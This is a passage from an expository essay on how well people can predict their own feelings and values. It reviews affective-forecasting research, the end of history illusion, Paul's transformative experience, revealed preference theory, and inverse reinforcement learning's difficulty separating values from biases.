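Kidney failure could still affect mood by an amount too small for this study to detect. With 49 people in each group, a comparison will reliably detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation, and a smaller one could matter a great deal over a lifetime. The disease may also do considerable harm to patients whose mood is normal. Someone who spends many hours a week attached to a dialysis machine may be cheerful and still want a transplant more than anything. If Raibley is right that health is part of well-being along with happiness, or if a person's good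 depends on what she wants or values, her mood is only part of the evidence of how well off she is.

One explanation of such mistakes is that people picture the wrong thing. The Happier Lives Institute's overview *Affective forecasting* (2025) gives the example of guessing how happy a blind person is. Most of us imagine how we would feel if we were blind, rather than how someone else feels, and we imagine going blind rather than being blind. The day a person loses her sight is terrible, but it is a small part of her life as a blind woman. We also tend to forget that the rest of life continues after a bad event. When a man whose girlfriend has left him predicts how he will feel in two months, he leaves out the lectures he will attend and the friends who will make him laugh.

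### Is the error an artefact of the question?

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in "Accuracy and Artifact" (2012) that much of this error comes from how psychologists ask the questions. A typical study asks people how they will feel in general if some event happens, and later asks how they feel in general without mentioning the event. But many people, with the event fresh in their minds, take the first question to mean how they will feel about the event. If so, their two answers are about different things, and the gap between them is not an error in prediction.

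Levine and colleagues tested this by asking participants to predict and later report their feelings about an election result, and did the same with an exam grade. Participants predicted quite accurately how strongly they would feel about the event itself. They overestimated only when they were asked to predict their feelings in general and the later question didn't mention the event. Most participants had misread the request to predict their general feelings, and explaining it more clearly reduced the error. A meta-analysis of earlier studies, in the same paper, found a similar pattern. Levine and colleagues concluded that the usual method partly caused the bias.

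Wilson and Gilbert replied in "The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well" (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradict their claim. They also criticised the methods of Levine's new studies. Levine responded that whether the bias appears depends on which feelings one asks about.

The break-up study is open to Levine's criticism. It asked students with past break-ups how happy they were "these days", while the forecasters had just read about a break-up. The forecasters may have been correctly estimating how they would feel when thinking about the break-up. This probably explains some of the gap of one and a half points, though the published averages don't show how much. The criticism seems less damaging to the job study, where people also failed to see that one rejection would be easier to bear than the other, which a general misreading of the question would not explain.

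If Levine is completely right, people know themselves better than the earlier studies implied, but they might still make bad decisions. A woman wondering whether to leave her partner has no psychologist there to clarify the question. If she, like most of Levine's participants, answers a question about her life in general by picturing the break-up, she will correctly predict how much the thought of it will hurt, but give that pain too much weight. A hedonist would judge the decision by how she will feel throughout an ordinary week, including the many hours when she is thinking about something else. On a theory based on her values, what she feels when she does think about the relationship may also matter, because her grief then reflects how much she cared about it.

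### Asking a stranger

If imagination leaves so much out, it might be better to ask someone who has had the experience. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this with speed dates. Each of 25 women students predicted how much she would enjoy a five-minute date with a male student, then went on the date and rated it. Some had seen the man's profile and photograph before predicting. The others had learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to *Time* magazine, the errors of the women who had only the other woman's rating were 49 per cent smaller than those of the women who saw the profile. Yet 84 per cent of the participants thought the profile would be the better guide.

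In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. As in the first experiment, their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how someone else had reacted than when they had information about the evaluation itself. Both the participants and independent judges expected the opposite. *Time* suggests that people resist using others' reactions as a guide because they like to think of themselves as unique.

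A simple model shows when a stranger's report should predict a woman's enjoyment of an experience better than her own imagination does. Suppose people's enjoyment of the experience varies around a common average with variance σ². If she uses one randomly chosen stranger's rating as her forecast, her expected squared error is 2σ², because both she and the stranger may differ from the average. She should therefore trust the stranger over her imagination if the expected squared error of her own forecasts is greater than 2σ². If she uses the mean of n strangers' ratings instead, her expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n). With ten strangers it falls to 1.1σ², but it never falls below σ², however many she asks, because she may still differ from the average herself.

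Strangers' reports are most useful where people's tastes are alike. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports Gilbert's prediction that if two random people each ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. He may be right, but the overlap is not much help, because people seldom have to choose between a very good experience and a very bad one. They choose between two jobs or two towns that are both fairly good, and a small difference in taste can reverse the order. Gilbert accepts that other people's reports are a poor guide where reactions vary widely.

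She can improve her chances by choosing whom to ask. Railton predicts that people with similar personal and social characteristics will tend to have similar values, and if he is right, σ² is smaller among people who resemble her. The women in the speed-dating study were students at the same university rating the same man, which may partly explain why one woman's rating predicted another's so well. Each woman made her forecast from either information about the man or a stranger's report of dating him. In life, a person can have both and use the report to correct what she imagines.

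Another person's report of an experience can help her predict what she will feel, but she may want to know more than that. A stranger's rating of a five-minute date is a poor guide to marriage. If a retired soldier tells a recruit that he was miserable for most of his service, the recruit learns something important about army life, but not whether he himself would find it worthwhile.

### Who is the better judge?

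Railton predicts from the wants/interests mechanism that, other things equal, people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, and that their knowledge of those interests will grow with experience. He says he can't confirm that these predictions are correct, but he thinks their agreement with widely held views counts in their favour.

The dialysis study supports the first prediction for present feelings. The patients could report how they felt, and healthy people who tried to imagine it got it wrong. A doctor or official who relies on imagination to decide how bad a patient's life is will probably make the same mistake. But a patient who predicts how she would feel in a life she has never lived is in much the same position as the healthy people who tried to imagine dialysis.

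In the speed-dating study, a stranger's report was a better guide than the woman's own imagination, but the stranger had met the man and she had not. The study is therefore not a counterexample, because other things were not equal and the woman still made the forecast herself. None of the experiments described here compares a person's prediction of her own feelings with a prediction by someone else who has the same information, so we cannot conclude that other people would choose better for her. But they can often give her the information she most needs, particularly when she is about to do something for the first time.

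People may not always get better at predicting their feelings with experience, because they tend to misremember their forecasts as closer to what they felt than they were. Someone who expected a rejection to ruin her year, but felt fine by March, may recall having expected to be fine. She then doesn't notice her error, so she can't learn from it and will be just as frightened of the next rejection.

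A person can check her predictions about her feelings with little effort. Before Nora the nurse spends her trial week in the seaside town, she can rate from one to seven how happy she expects to be there on an ordinary working day, and leave the written rating at home. When she talks to people who moved there two years ago, she will probably learn more by asking how they felt last Tuesday than by asking why they like the place, since the reasons they think of may only be the ones that are easy to put into words. During the week, she can rate her mood a few times a day, including while doing laundry, and compare the average with her forecast when she gets home.

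## How well can a person predict how her values will change?

In her written forecast of her mood in the seaside town, Nora assumes that she will keep wanting the same things from a town. Suppose that after ten years there she cares little about the sea and a lot about living near her sister. She may have predicted her mood on an ordinary Tuesday quite well and still have chosen a life that no longer suits her. So it matters whether people can foresee changes in their values as well as their feelings.

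### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all of them visitors to the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the main studies, they randomly assigned each person to report how she had been ten years earlier or to predict how she would be ten years later. They measured how much this differed from how she was now, ignoring the direction of the change. They compared the predictions of people at each age with the reports of people ten years older, rather than following the same people over time. For example, they checked what 18-year-olds expected of the next decade against what 28-year-olds remembered of the previous one.

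They made this comparison for personality (7,519 people), values (2,717) and tastes (7,130). For values, people rated the importance of ten things such as security, success and pleasure. For tastes, they said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday had changed or would change. In all three studies, reporters recalled more change than predictors expected. The regression coefficients were 0.14 for personality, 0.46 for values and 0.19 for tastes. If these are standardised, the gaps were very roughly 0.3, 1 and 0.4 standard deviations, so the gap was by far the largest for values. The gap between recalled and predicted change was smaller among older people, but it was still present in those over fifty.

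Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end of history illusion, because people of every age seemed to believe that they had recently become who they would always be. They suggest that people find it hard to imagine particular changes and so conclude that change is unlikely, or that people are too pleased with themselves to expect any. In a further study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

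### Is it an illusion?

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues had no data on how much their participants really changed. Perhaps the predictors were right and the reporters exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers had tried to rule this out with an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They compared correlations, which would be 1 if nobody changed. The correlation between the two American measurements was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between the French reporters' present and remembered personalities and lower than the 0.65 between the predictors' present and expected ones. So the reporters seem to have remembered about the right amount of change. But the two surveys used different questionnaires, as Jarrett points out, and the researchers made no such check for values.

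Jarrett also doubts the concert comparison. Someone who looks back at an old favourite band may know that its later albums were bad, or may have seen it play many times since.

A more serious problem is that predictors had to give a single answer. Suppose a woman rates the importance of security at 5, and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7 in ten years' time. Her best single guess is 5, so the researchers record that she expects no change. Ten years later she will report a change of 2, whichever way she has moved. If x is her rating now and X is her rating in ten years, then

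|x − E(X)| ≤ E|x − X|,

where E is the average she expects. The two sides are equal only if she is sure which way she will move, if she moves at all. A gap between predicted and reported change would therefore appear even if everyone's expectations were perfectly accurate.

Berreby reports the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's version of this objection, which is about tastes. If each of a man's five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing, he should answer "the same" when asked about each one, even though he should expect one or two to change.

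Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years or would change over the next ten, and the predicted change was again smaller than the reported change. This answers the objection for people's general view of themselves. But they did not ask such a general question about values, so their result for values, the largest they found, is among the least secure.

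Other evidence also suggests that people think of themselves and others as more fixed than they are. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, without asking in which direction. People rated personality traits among the most stable. In eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants, however, the averages of personality traits changed about as much as those of many characteristics people consider changeable, such as self-esteem. The inequality does not affect this result, but values may change differently from personality. The average importance people attached to religion, which is close to being a value, changed the least in total of the 32 characteristics the researchers tracked.

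People who predict little change may also be applying a reasonable belief about what is normal at their age. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, participants aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect either trait to change in the next ten. Their beliefs about openness roughly match research findings that it rises on average until adolescence and then levels off.

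### Following the same people

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. At the start, the students rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. Averaged over all the measures, the students predicted slightly less change than they later remembered, as in the French surveys. But their ratings actually changed much more than they had predicted (by 0.72 standard deviations) or remembered (by 0.51). So it seems unlikely that the French reporters' memories greatly exaggerated how much they had changed.

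Some of this measured change was probably noise, since people's answers vary from day to day even when they themselves haven't changed. Only one measure, a ten-item personality questionnaire, did not fit the pattern. It gives more consistent results over two weeks than the five-item version the students also completed.

The students also expected more improvement than occurred, which neither noise nor the inequality explains. The researchers counted a rise in the importance of a value as an improvement because other people had said they would welcome a rise in nearly all of the ten values. On average, the students expected to care more about the values than they later did, and predictions were least accurate among students whose ratings fell. That is partly to be expected, since if nearly everyone predicts a slight rise, the predictions of those whose ratings fall will be less accurate. Still,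 a student asked about her future seems more likely to think of what she will come to care about than of what she will stop caring about.

A dispute about life satisfaction shows that an average can hide individual changes. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three surveys of 2,390 American adults, taken about nine years apart. Average satisfaction hardly changed. About 38 per cent of people correctly predicted how much theirs would change, 26 per cent expected too much change and 36 per cent too little. They concluded that most people do not underestimate change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the data and found that individuals' satisfaction changed a little more than they had predicted. They compare the people surveyed to the lifts in a skyscraper,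 whose average height stays much the same while each lift goes up and down. The analogy is sound, but they again compared single predictions with the size of actual changes, so part of the small gap they found may come from the inequality.

### How stable are values?

The most direct evidence comes from asking the same people about their values repeatedly. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, analysed the answers of 1,599 Dutch people who took part in seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. For each person, they correlated the order of importance of nine values at the beginning with the order at the end. The average correlation was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation between the two.

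Participants varied around this average, with a quarter having a correlation above 0.84 and another quarter below 0.47. The lowest correlation was −0.97, from a person who had almost reversed the order of her values, unless she had misread the questionnaire. The youngest group, whose average age was about 21 in 2008, had an average correlation of 0.48, and a quarter of them were below 0.29.

Leijen and colleagues also looked at whether people who cared more than others about a value such as security in 2008 still did in 2020. Averaged over the nine values, the correlation between 2008 and 2020 scores was 0.44, but the correlation over one year was only 0.53. People can hardly have changed so much in one year and then so little in the next eleven, so much of the apparent change must be noise. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch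 adults*, cite earlier research on other samples that found an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks.

We can roughly correct for noise by dividing the twelve-year correlation by a short-term one. This gives 0.83 with the one-year figure (0.44/0.53) and 0.59 with the six-week figure (0.44/0.75). Suppose someone uses only how much a woman cares about security today to predict how much she will care about it in twelve years, compared with other people. If the correlation is r, his typical error is √(1 − r²) times what it would be if he guessed the average for everyone. Knowing her present values therefore makes his error about 20 to 45 per cent smaller, which is useful but leaves a lot uncertain.

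The average direction of change is easier to predict. In the youngest Dutch group, helping others, equality, independence and security became more important over the twelve years, while excitement and social recognition became less important. Pleasure, achievement and conformity did not change in importance. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German surveys that followed people for 18 and 26 years, and found that values keep changing until about age forty. Concern for others and for order and tradition grows, while concern for success and power declines.

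Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered all seven surveys. These were about a quarter of those who answered the first, and they may be unusually steady people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included people who answered only some of the surveys, for a sample of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. They also found that individuals' values changed, and that younger adults' values changed more.

These surveys measure very broad values, so they may miss large changes in what someone arranges her week around and would defend on reflection. The cellist could give up music for pottery and still rate creativity the same as before. A new mother might rate being helpful no higher than she used to, although nearly all her help now goes to her baby.

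### Paul's argument

Values also change because of things people decide to do. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of these decisions present a deeper problem than error or noise. An experience is transformative, in her sense, if it teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and also changes what she cares about. Tasting durian for the first time does only the first. Paul's main real example is having a first child. Her argument, which she first set out in "What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting", runs roughly as follows:

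1. To choose rationally by the ordinary standard, a person must put a value on each possible outcome, weight it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total.
2. When she decides whether to have a child, much of the value of each outcome lies in what it would be like for her to live that life.
3. She cannot know what being a parent would be like until she is one, so she cannot put a value on it.
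4. Becoming a parent may also change what she cares about, and with it the values by which she judges the outcome.
5. So if she tries to choose by what each life would be like, the ordinary standard cannot guide her.

Unlike a gambler, who knows how much she would like to win, Paul's prospective parent doesn't know how much she would like what she is choosing, however good her information about the probabilities. To support the third premise, Paul uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she seems to learn something new when she first sees red. Paul thinks that people who have not felt a parent's love for her own child similarly can't know what it is like.

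To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose the cellist is considering having a child. At present she would hate to give up playing. Two years after the birth, she may find that she has hardly touched the cello and doesn't mind, or that she minds very much. By her present values, the first future contains a serious loss, but the woman living in it would see none. (Which judgement should count is a separate problem, and it would arise even if she could foresee everything.) There is some evidence that parenthood changes people's values. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues reported in 2018 that new mothers came to care more about conservation values, which include security and tradition. But the cellist can't tell from this average how her own values will change.

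Paul agrees that a person can judge some experiences without having had them, and can sensibly refuse to be eaten by a shark. Her argument applies only when the unknown outcome might be very good or very bad.

### Statistics, imagination and other reasons

The most natural reply is that the cellist can ask parents. She may not know what having a child is like, but she can find out how often people like her are glad they had one. Richard Pettigrew has shown how to fit this into decision theory. She lists the kinds of parent she might become, estimates the probability pⱼ of each, and multiplies it by uⱼ, the value parenthood would have for her if she became that kind of parent. The expected value of having a child is the sum of pⱼuⱼ. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth −5, the expected value is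 5.5. She should have the child if remaining childless is worth less than that.

Paul has two answers. The first is that the figures describe people in general, while the cellist needs to know which kind of parent she would be. This makes the probabilities uncertain, but not useless. The second is that someone who simply follows the statistics gives up deciding for herself. It does seem odd for a woman who has always longed for a child to drop the idea because a survey found that parents are slightly less satisfied. But the cellist doesn't have to simply follow the survey. She can look for parents who once cared about music as much as she does, ask what happened to that interest, and decide how far she resembles them. It is hard to see why this would be less her own decision than one based on imagining life with a baby.

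Another problem is that the 10 comes from parents, and parenthood has changed how they measure value. This matters little on a hedonist theory, because a childless woman and a mother can both be more or less happy, so statistics could in principle settle the question. But if well-being depends on a person's values, the cellist also has to decide how much a mother's satisfaction by a mother's standards is worth by the cellist's current standards, and she can't learn that from parents' reports.

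Amy Kind thinks philosophers underestimate what imagination can do. The cellist may have looked after her niece for a week, sat up with a sick friend, and loved a younger brother since the day he was born. From experiences like these she could build a partial picture of parenthood. Paul replies that the missing part, her attachment to her own child, may matter most. Psychologists could partly test whether this attachment is so different from everything before it by asking couples expecting a first child and couples expecting a second to predict how having the child will change their values. If Paul is right, the second group should predict much more accurately, because they already know what it is like to be attached to their own child.

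Other critics reject the second premise. People have children because they want to raise someone, continue a family or share a project with a partner, and they can know that they value these things without knowing what parenthood feels like. Elizabeth Barnes argues that a woman who firmly does not want children can rationally decline to have them because of what she cares about now, even if she might have been glad of a child afterwards. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli tested the premise empirically in "Transformative Decisions" (2018) and concluded that what an experience would be like matters less in such decisions than Paul assumes. Their study is useful evidence, but people are not very good at reporting why they choose as they do, and they may give the more respectable reasons.

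Paul accepts that a person can choose on such grounds. Her conclusion applies only to someone who tries to decide by imagining what each life would be like, which Paul thinks is how people in rich modern societies believe they ought to decide. But the critics still face the difficulty, because the fourth premise applies to other reasons too. If the cellist stays childless for the sake of her music, she is relying on a value that parenthood might have weakened. If she has a child to share a project with her partner, she may stop caring about the project.

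### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution is that a person can choose a transformative experience because she wants to discover what it is like and who she will become. She can value the discovery in advance, whether or not the life she discovers is pleasant. The cellist would then ask whether she would rather find out what being a mother is like or keep the life she knows.

This may well describe how some people come to emigrate or join a monastery, but it is incomplete as a general solution. Going to prison would also teach the cellist something she cannot now imagine and would probably change what she cares about, but this gives her very little reason to go. Discovery seems worth the risk only if what she discovers is unlikely to be terrible. To know that about parenthood, she has to rely on what parents say and how their lives seem to go. Paul already treats outcomes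 known to be bad as a separate matter, so she could accept this. But if the cellist can learn from statistics that parenthood is unlikely to be terrible, it is not clear why she cannot also learn from them roughly how good it is likely to be.

Paul's description of the choice also makes remaining childless seem more familiar than it is. The cellist knows what it is like to have no children at thirty-two, but not at sixty, when her friends have grandchildren. She will discover something either way, so a love of discovery may not help her choose.

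### What is hard to predict and what is impossible

Gradual changes in values are hard to predict, but a person can do better than assume there will be none. Nora can look at how much people's values usually change at her age. She can also ask how much her own have changed in the last ten years, and expect somewhat less change in the next ten. The French participants who recalled past changes in their personalities apparently got the amount right, while the predictors expected too little change, so memory may be a better guide here than imagination. This method would help her estimate how much her values will change, but not in which direction. If she expects a large change, she has a reason to rent in the seaside town before she buys.

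Some changes in values are logically impossible to predict in detail. Karl Popper pointed out that nobody can foresee what people will only discover later, because foreseeing the discovery would mean making it now. Similarly, if an argument the cellist has never heard is going to convince her that eating meat is wrong, she can't now say what the argument is. If she could, and found it convincing, her values would already have changed. She can still predict that books will probably change her mind again, because they have before.

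Parenthood is different from both. The cellist can predict that she would probably love her child, care more about security and practise less, and other parents can help her put rough odds on each. But if Paul is right about the third premise, she cannot appreciate beforehand what it is like to care about someone in that way. Similarly, a man blind from birth can predict as well as anyone that drivers will stop at a red light, but this would not help him decide whether seeing red was worth a dangerous operation. The cellist's predictions may be enough for her to decide whether to save money or move to a bigger flat, and still leave her unsure whether she wants to change in the ways she predicts.

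## What do a person's choices show about what she values?

The cellist can consult her own feelings when she wonders whether to have a child. Her neighbour, her bank and a website that recommends films to her can't, so they rely mostly on what she does. Economists do too, and revealed preference theory is their attempt to work out exactly what an observer can infer from choices. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 because he wanted to define preferences in terms of choices, so that economists would no longer have to refer to unobservable states of mind.

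### Samuelson's consistency condition

Suppose a woman buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another. On Samuelson's theory, her choice reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. To be consistent, she must then never buy the second when she could have afforded the first, unless she is indifferent between them. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

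Suppose she spends 10 euros a week on packets of coffee and tea, and the prices change between two weeks.

| | Price of coffee, tea | She buys (coffee, tea) | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |

In each week she could have afforded the basket she bought in the other. In the first week she chose the basket with more tea over the other, and in the second she did the reverse, so no fixed strict ranking fits both choices. Indifference between the baskets can't explain her choices either, provided she always likes to have more. In the first week, she could have bought four packets of coffee and three of tea with her 10 euros, which is more than the second week's basket. If she were indifferent between the two baskets she bought, she would have preferred this third one to both and should have bought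 it instead.

When a person's choices are consistent, an observer can build a ranking from them. Suppose she picks x over y, and y over z. Offered all three, she can't consistently pick y, which she rejected for x, or z, which she rejected for y. So she picks x, and must also pick x over z. If she chooses this consistently from every possible menu, her choices fit a complete ranking without cycles, and she always takes the highest-ranked option available. An observer of real purchases never sees every menu, so needs a stronger condition that also rules out longer cycles.

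The woman in the coffee and tea example is not necessarily irrational. She may take a high price as a sign of quality, or a brother who drinks coffee may have come to stay in the second week.

### Belief, commitment and the menu

Consistent choices can also be misleading, because they depend on what the person believes. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She had only drunk a potion that imitates death, so he could have eloped with her. If choices reveal preferences, Romeo preferred dying to eloping with Juliet. The cellist who stayed at home because she thought the pool was closed made the same kind of mistake, with less serious consequences.

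A defender of Samuelson could say that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits a person's choices. Hausman replies that they don't consistently use it that way. When Donald Trump was elected, shares in private prisons rose because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing those prisons. To explain the rise, an economist has to cite investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns. But investors choose shares, not returns, so this is not a revealed preference.

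Some theorists define preference instead by what a person would choose if she had the chance. That gives up Samuelson's aim of relying only on observable choices, because a hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than a state of mind. It also doesn't solve the problem that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Hausman imagines giving King Charles one button that keeps the United States in NATO and another that takes it out. We can't predict which he would press without knowing what he thinks the buttons do. Francesco Guala argues that preferences are dispositions, rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states, and that these dispositions depend on beliefs and can have many underlying causes. If he is right, economists don't have to specify the psychological causes of preferences, but they still have to make assumptions about beliefs.

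Even if an observer knows what a person believes, her choice may not show what she thinks is best for her. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen used the word "commitment" for choosing an act that one expects to leave one worse off than an available alternative. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second points out that this is the one he has got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he was happier for his friend to have the large one, he has lost nothing. Sen thinks the first boy's anger suggests that he would have been acting from commitment.

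Economists can count a person's commitments among her preferences, which makes her choices easier to predict. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) points out that preferences in this broad sense are no longer closely linked to her welfare. For example, the choices of Raibley's dissident show that she prefers to protest, but not that protesting is good for her.

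People can also violate the consistency condition for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the basket or nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Another guest is happy to stay for tea, but goes home at once when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Neither guest's tastes have changed. An orange would make taking the apple less rude, and the second guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

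We could make Erna's preferences consistent by describing her options more fully. She prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, but prefers taking an apple to taking nothing when there is other fruit, and these preferences do not conflict. But the same method can excuse any inconsistency. In Hausman's example, Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The circle disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options. John Broome proposes that we treat outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His rule gives the right result for Erna, but an observer who uses it has to decide what it is rational to care about, which he can't learn from her choices.

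### A doughnut or a salad

The problem is easiest to see in a single choice. Suppose a doughnut would give a woman 6 units of benefit now and nothing later, while a salad would give her 2 now and 8 later. She takes the doughnut. If w is the weight she gives to later benefits, this is what we should expect whenever

2 + 8w < 6,

that is, whenever w is less than 0.5. With a weight of 0.4, the salad counts for only 5.2 when she decides, although she would get 10 from it in all.

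But an observer who sees only that she took the doughnut can't tell whether she gave later benefits too little weight. She may give them their full weight and care less about what the salad does for her. If the salad's later benefit is worth 3 to her rather than 8, the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the salad 5, so taking the doughnut is no mistake.

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a method of working out from behaviour what a person or machine is trying to achieve. The program looks for a reward function that would make sense of what the person does. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Most of these programs assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that many human errors are systematic.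 Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit isn't making random slips. A program could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

They model one systematic error, hyperbolic discounting, by dividing the value of a benefit d steps in the future by 1 + kd. If k is 1.5, a benefit one step away has a weight of 0.4, and a benefit two steps away has a weight of 0.25. At the counter, the woman prefers the doughnut, which is worth 6 to her, to the salad, which is worth 2 + 8 × 0.4 = 5.2. But one step earlier, the doughnut is worth 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and the salad is worth 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.8. So she sets out for the salad and ends up choosing the doughnut. A woman who didn't discount the salad's later benefit but cared less about it would have preferred the doughnut at both times.

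Evans and colleagues use this to interpret routes on a simple map. Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path, which passes a doughnut shop. She hasn't foreseen the temptation, and she goes into the shop. Beth, who has similar preferences, foresees it and takes a longer route to the cafe. Their program models many possible people with different preferences, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error. It calculates how probable the observed route would be for each person and uses the results to update its estimates.

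In one test, someone went to the doughnut shop twice, and to the cafe once by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as random error. The researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought she preferred the cafe. That is close to what chance would produce, so the result doesn't show that most people agree with the program, though it does show that many people consider more than the number of visits.

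In two related experiments, people's explanations of a walker's route depended on what they already knew about the walker. In the first, 120 people had seen the walker go to the cafe twice before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's route and Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw one of the two routes without any history and wrote their own explanations. They were more likely to mention false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, some thought the walker on Beth's route had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

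### Why more behaviour does not settle it

It might seem that the observer only needs to watch for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that he can already predict perfectly what the person would do in every situation. He then tries to explain her behaviour by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it includes all her reasoning and all her biases. They point out that for any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour he observes. At least three strange explanations therefore always fit:

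- She values nothing, and would behave as she does whatever she valued.
- At every moment she values doing exactly what she does, and she does it perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always makes the worst choice by her own standards.

Scientists usually deal with strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three strange explanations add almost nothing to this description, so they are among the simplest. A more sensible explanation must also specify her biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would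 have to say how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Besides, any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which all the values are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given. The woman's behaviour may fit the explanation that she wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to temptation, but it fits equally well that she wants to be unhealthy and usually fails. A helper who makes no further assumptions could do great harm. Whatever he does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make his loss at least half as great as the worst possible.

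Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the strange ones. They support this by showing how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest. But the mirror image needs only a language in which it is easy to reverse a sign, so a helper seems unable to use simplicity to determine whether the woman wants to be healthy or ill.

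Another way to infer what a person values is to look at how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that also requires interpretation.

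### Which assumptions would separate values from errors?

People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that people did not learn these beliefs from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions.

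The usual assumption is that people make mistakes at random and rarely make serious ones. If the woman takes the doughnut nearly every day, this assumption implies that she prefers it. The assumption is reasonable for someone choosing between two brands of rice, but poor for the daily smoker. Evans and colleagues replace it with a particular theory of temptation. Their program can then infer that the woman prefers the salad, but its inference will be wrong if her difficulty is something the theory leaves out, such as shyness about asking for the salad menu.

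An observer can also learn about people's errors in situations where he already knows their goals. If he watches many people trying to reach a known destination and sees how they go wrong, he can correct for similar errors when he doesn't know the goal. He has to assume that the woman makes the same sorts of mistakes as the others, and that she makes them when choosing lunch as well as when finding her way.

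Or he can decide that some of her choices express her values better than others. He might trust what she orders the day before over what she takes at the counter. Many people would find this natural, but her behaviour alone doesn't show that he is right. Perhaps she orders salad in advance to impress her colleagues, and only admits to herself what she wants when she smells the doughnuts.

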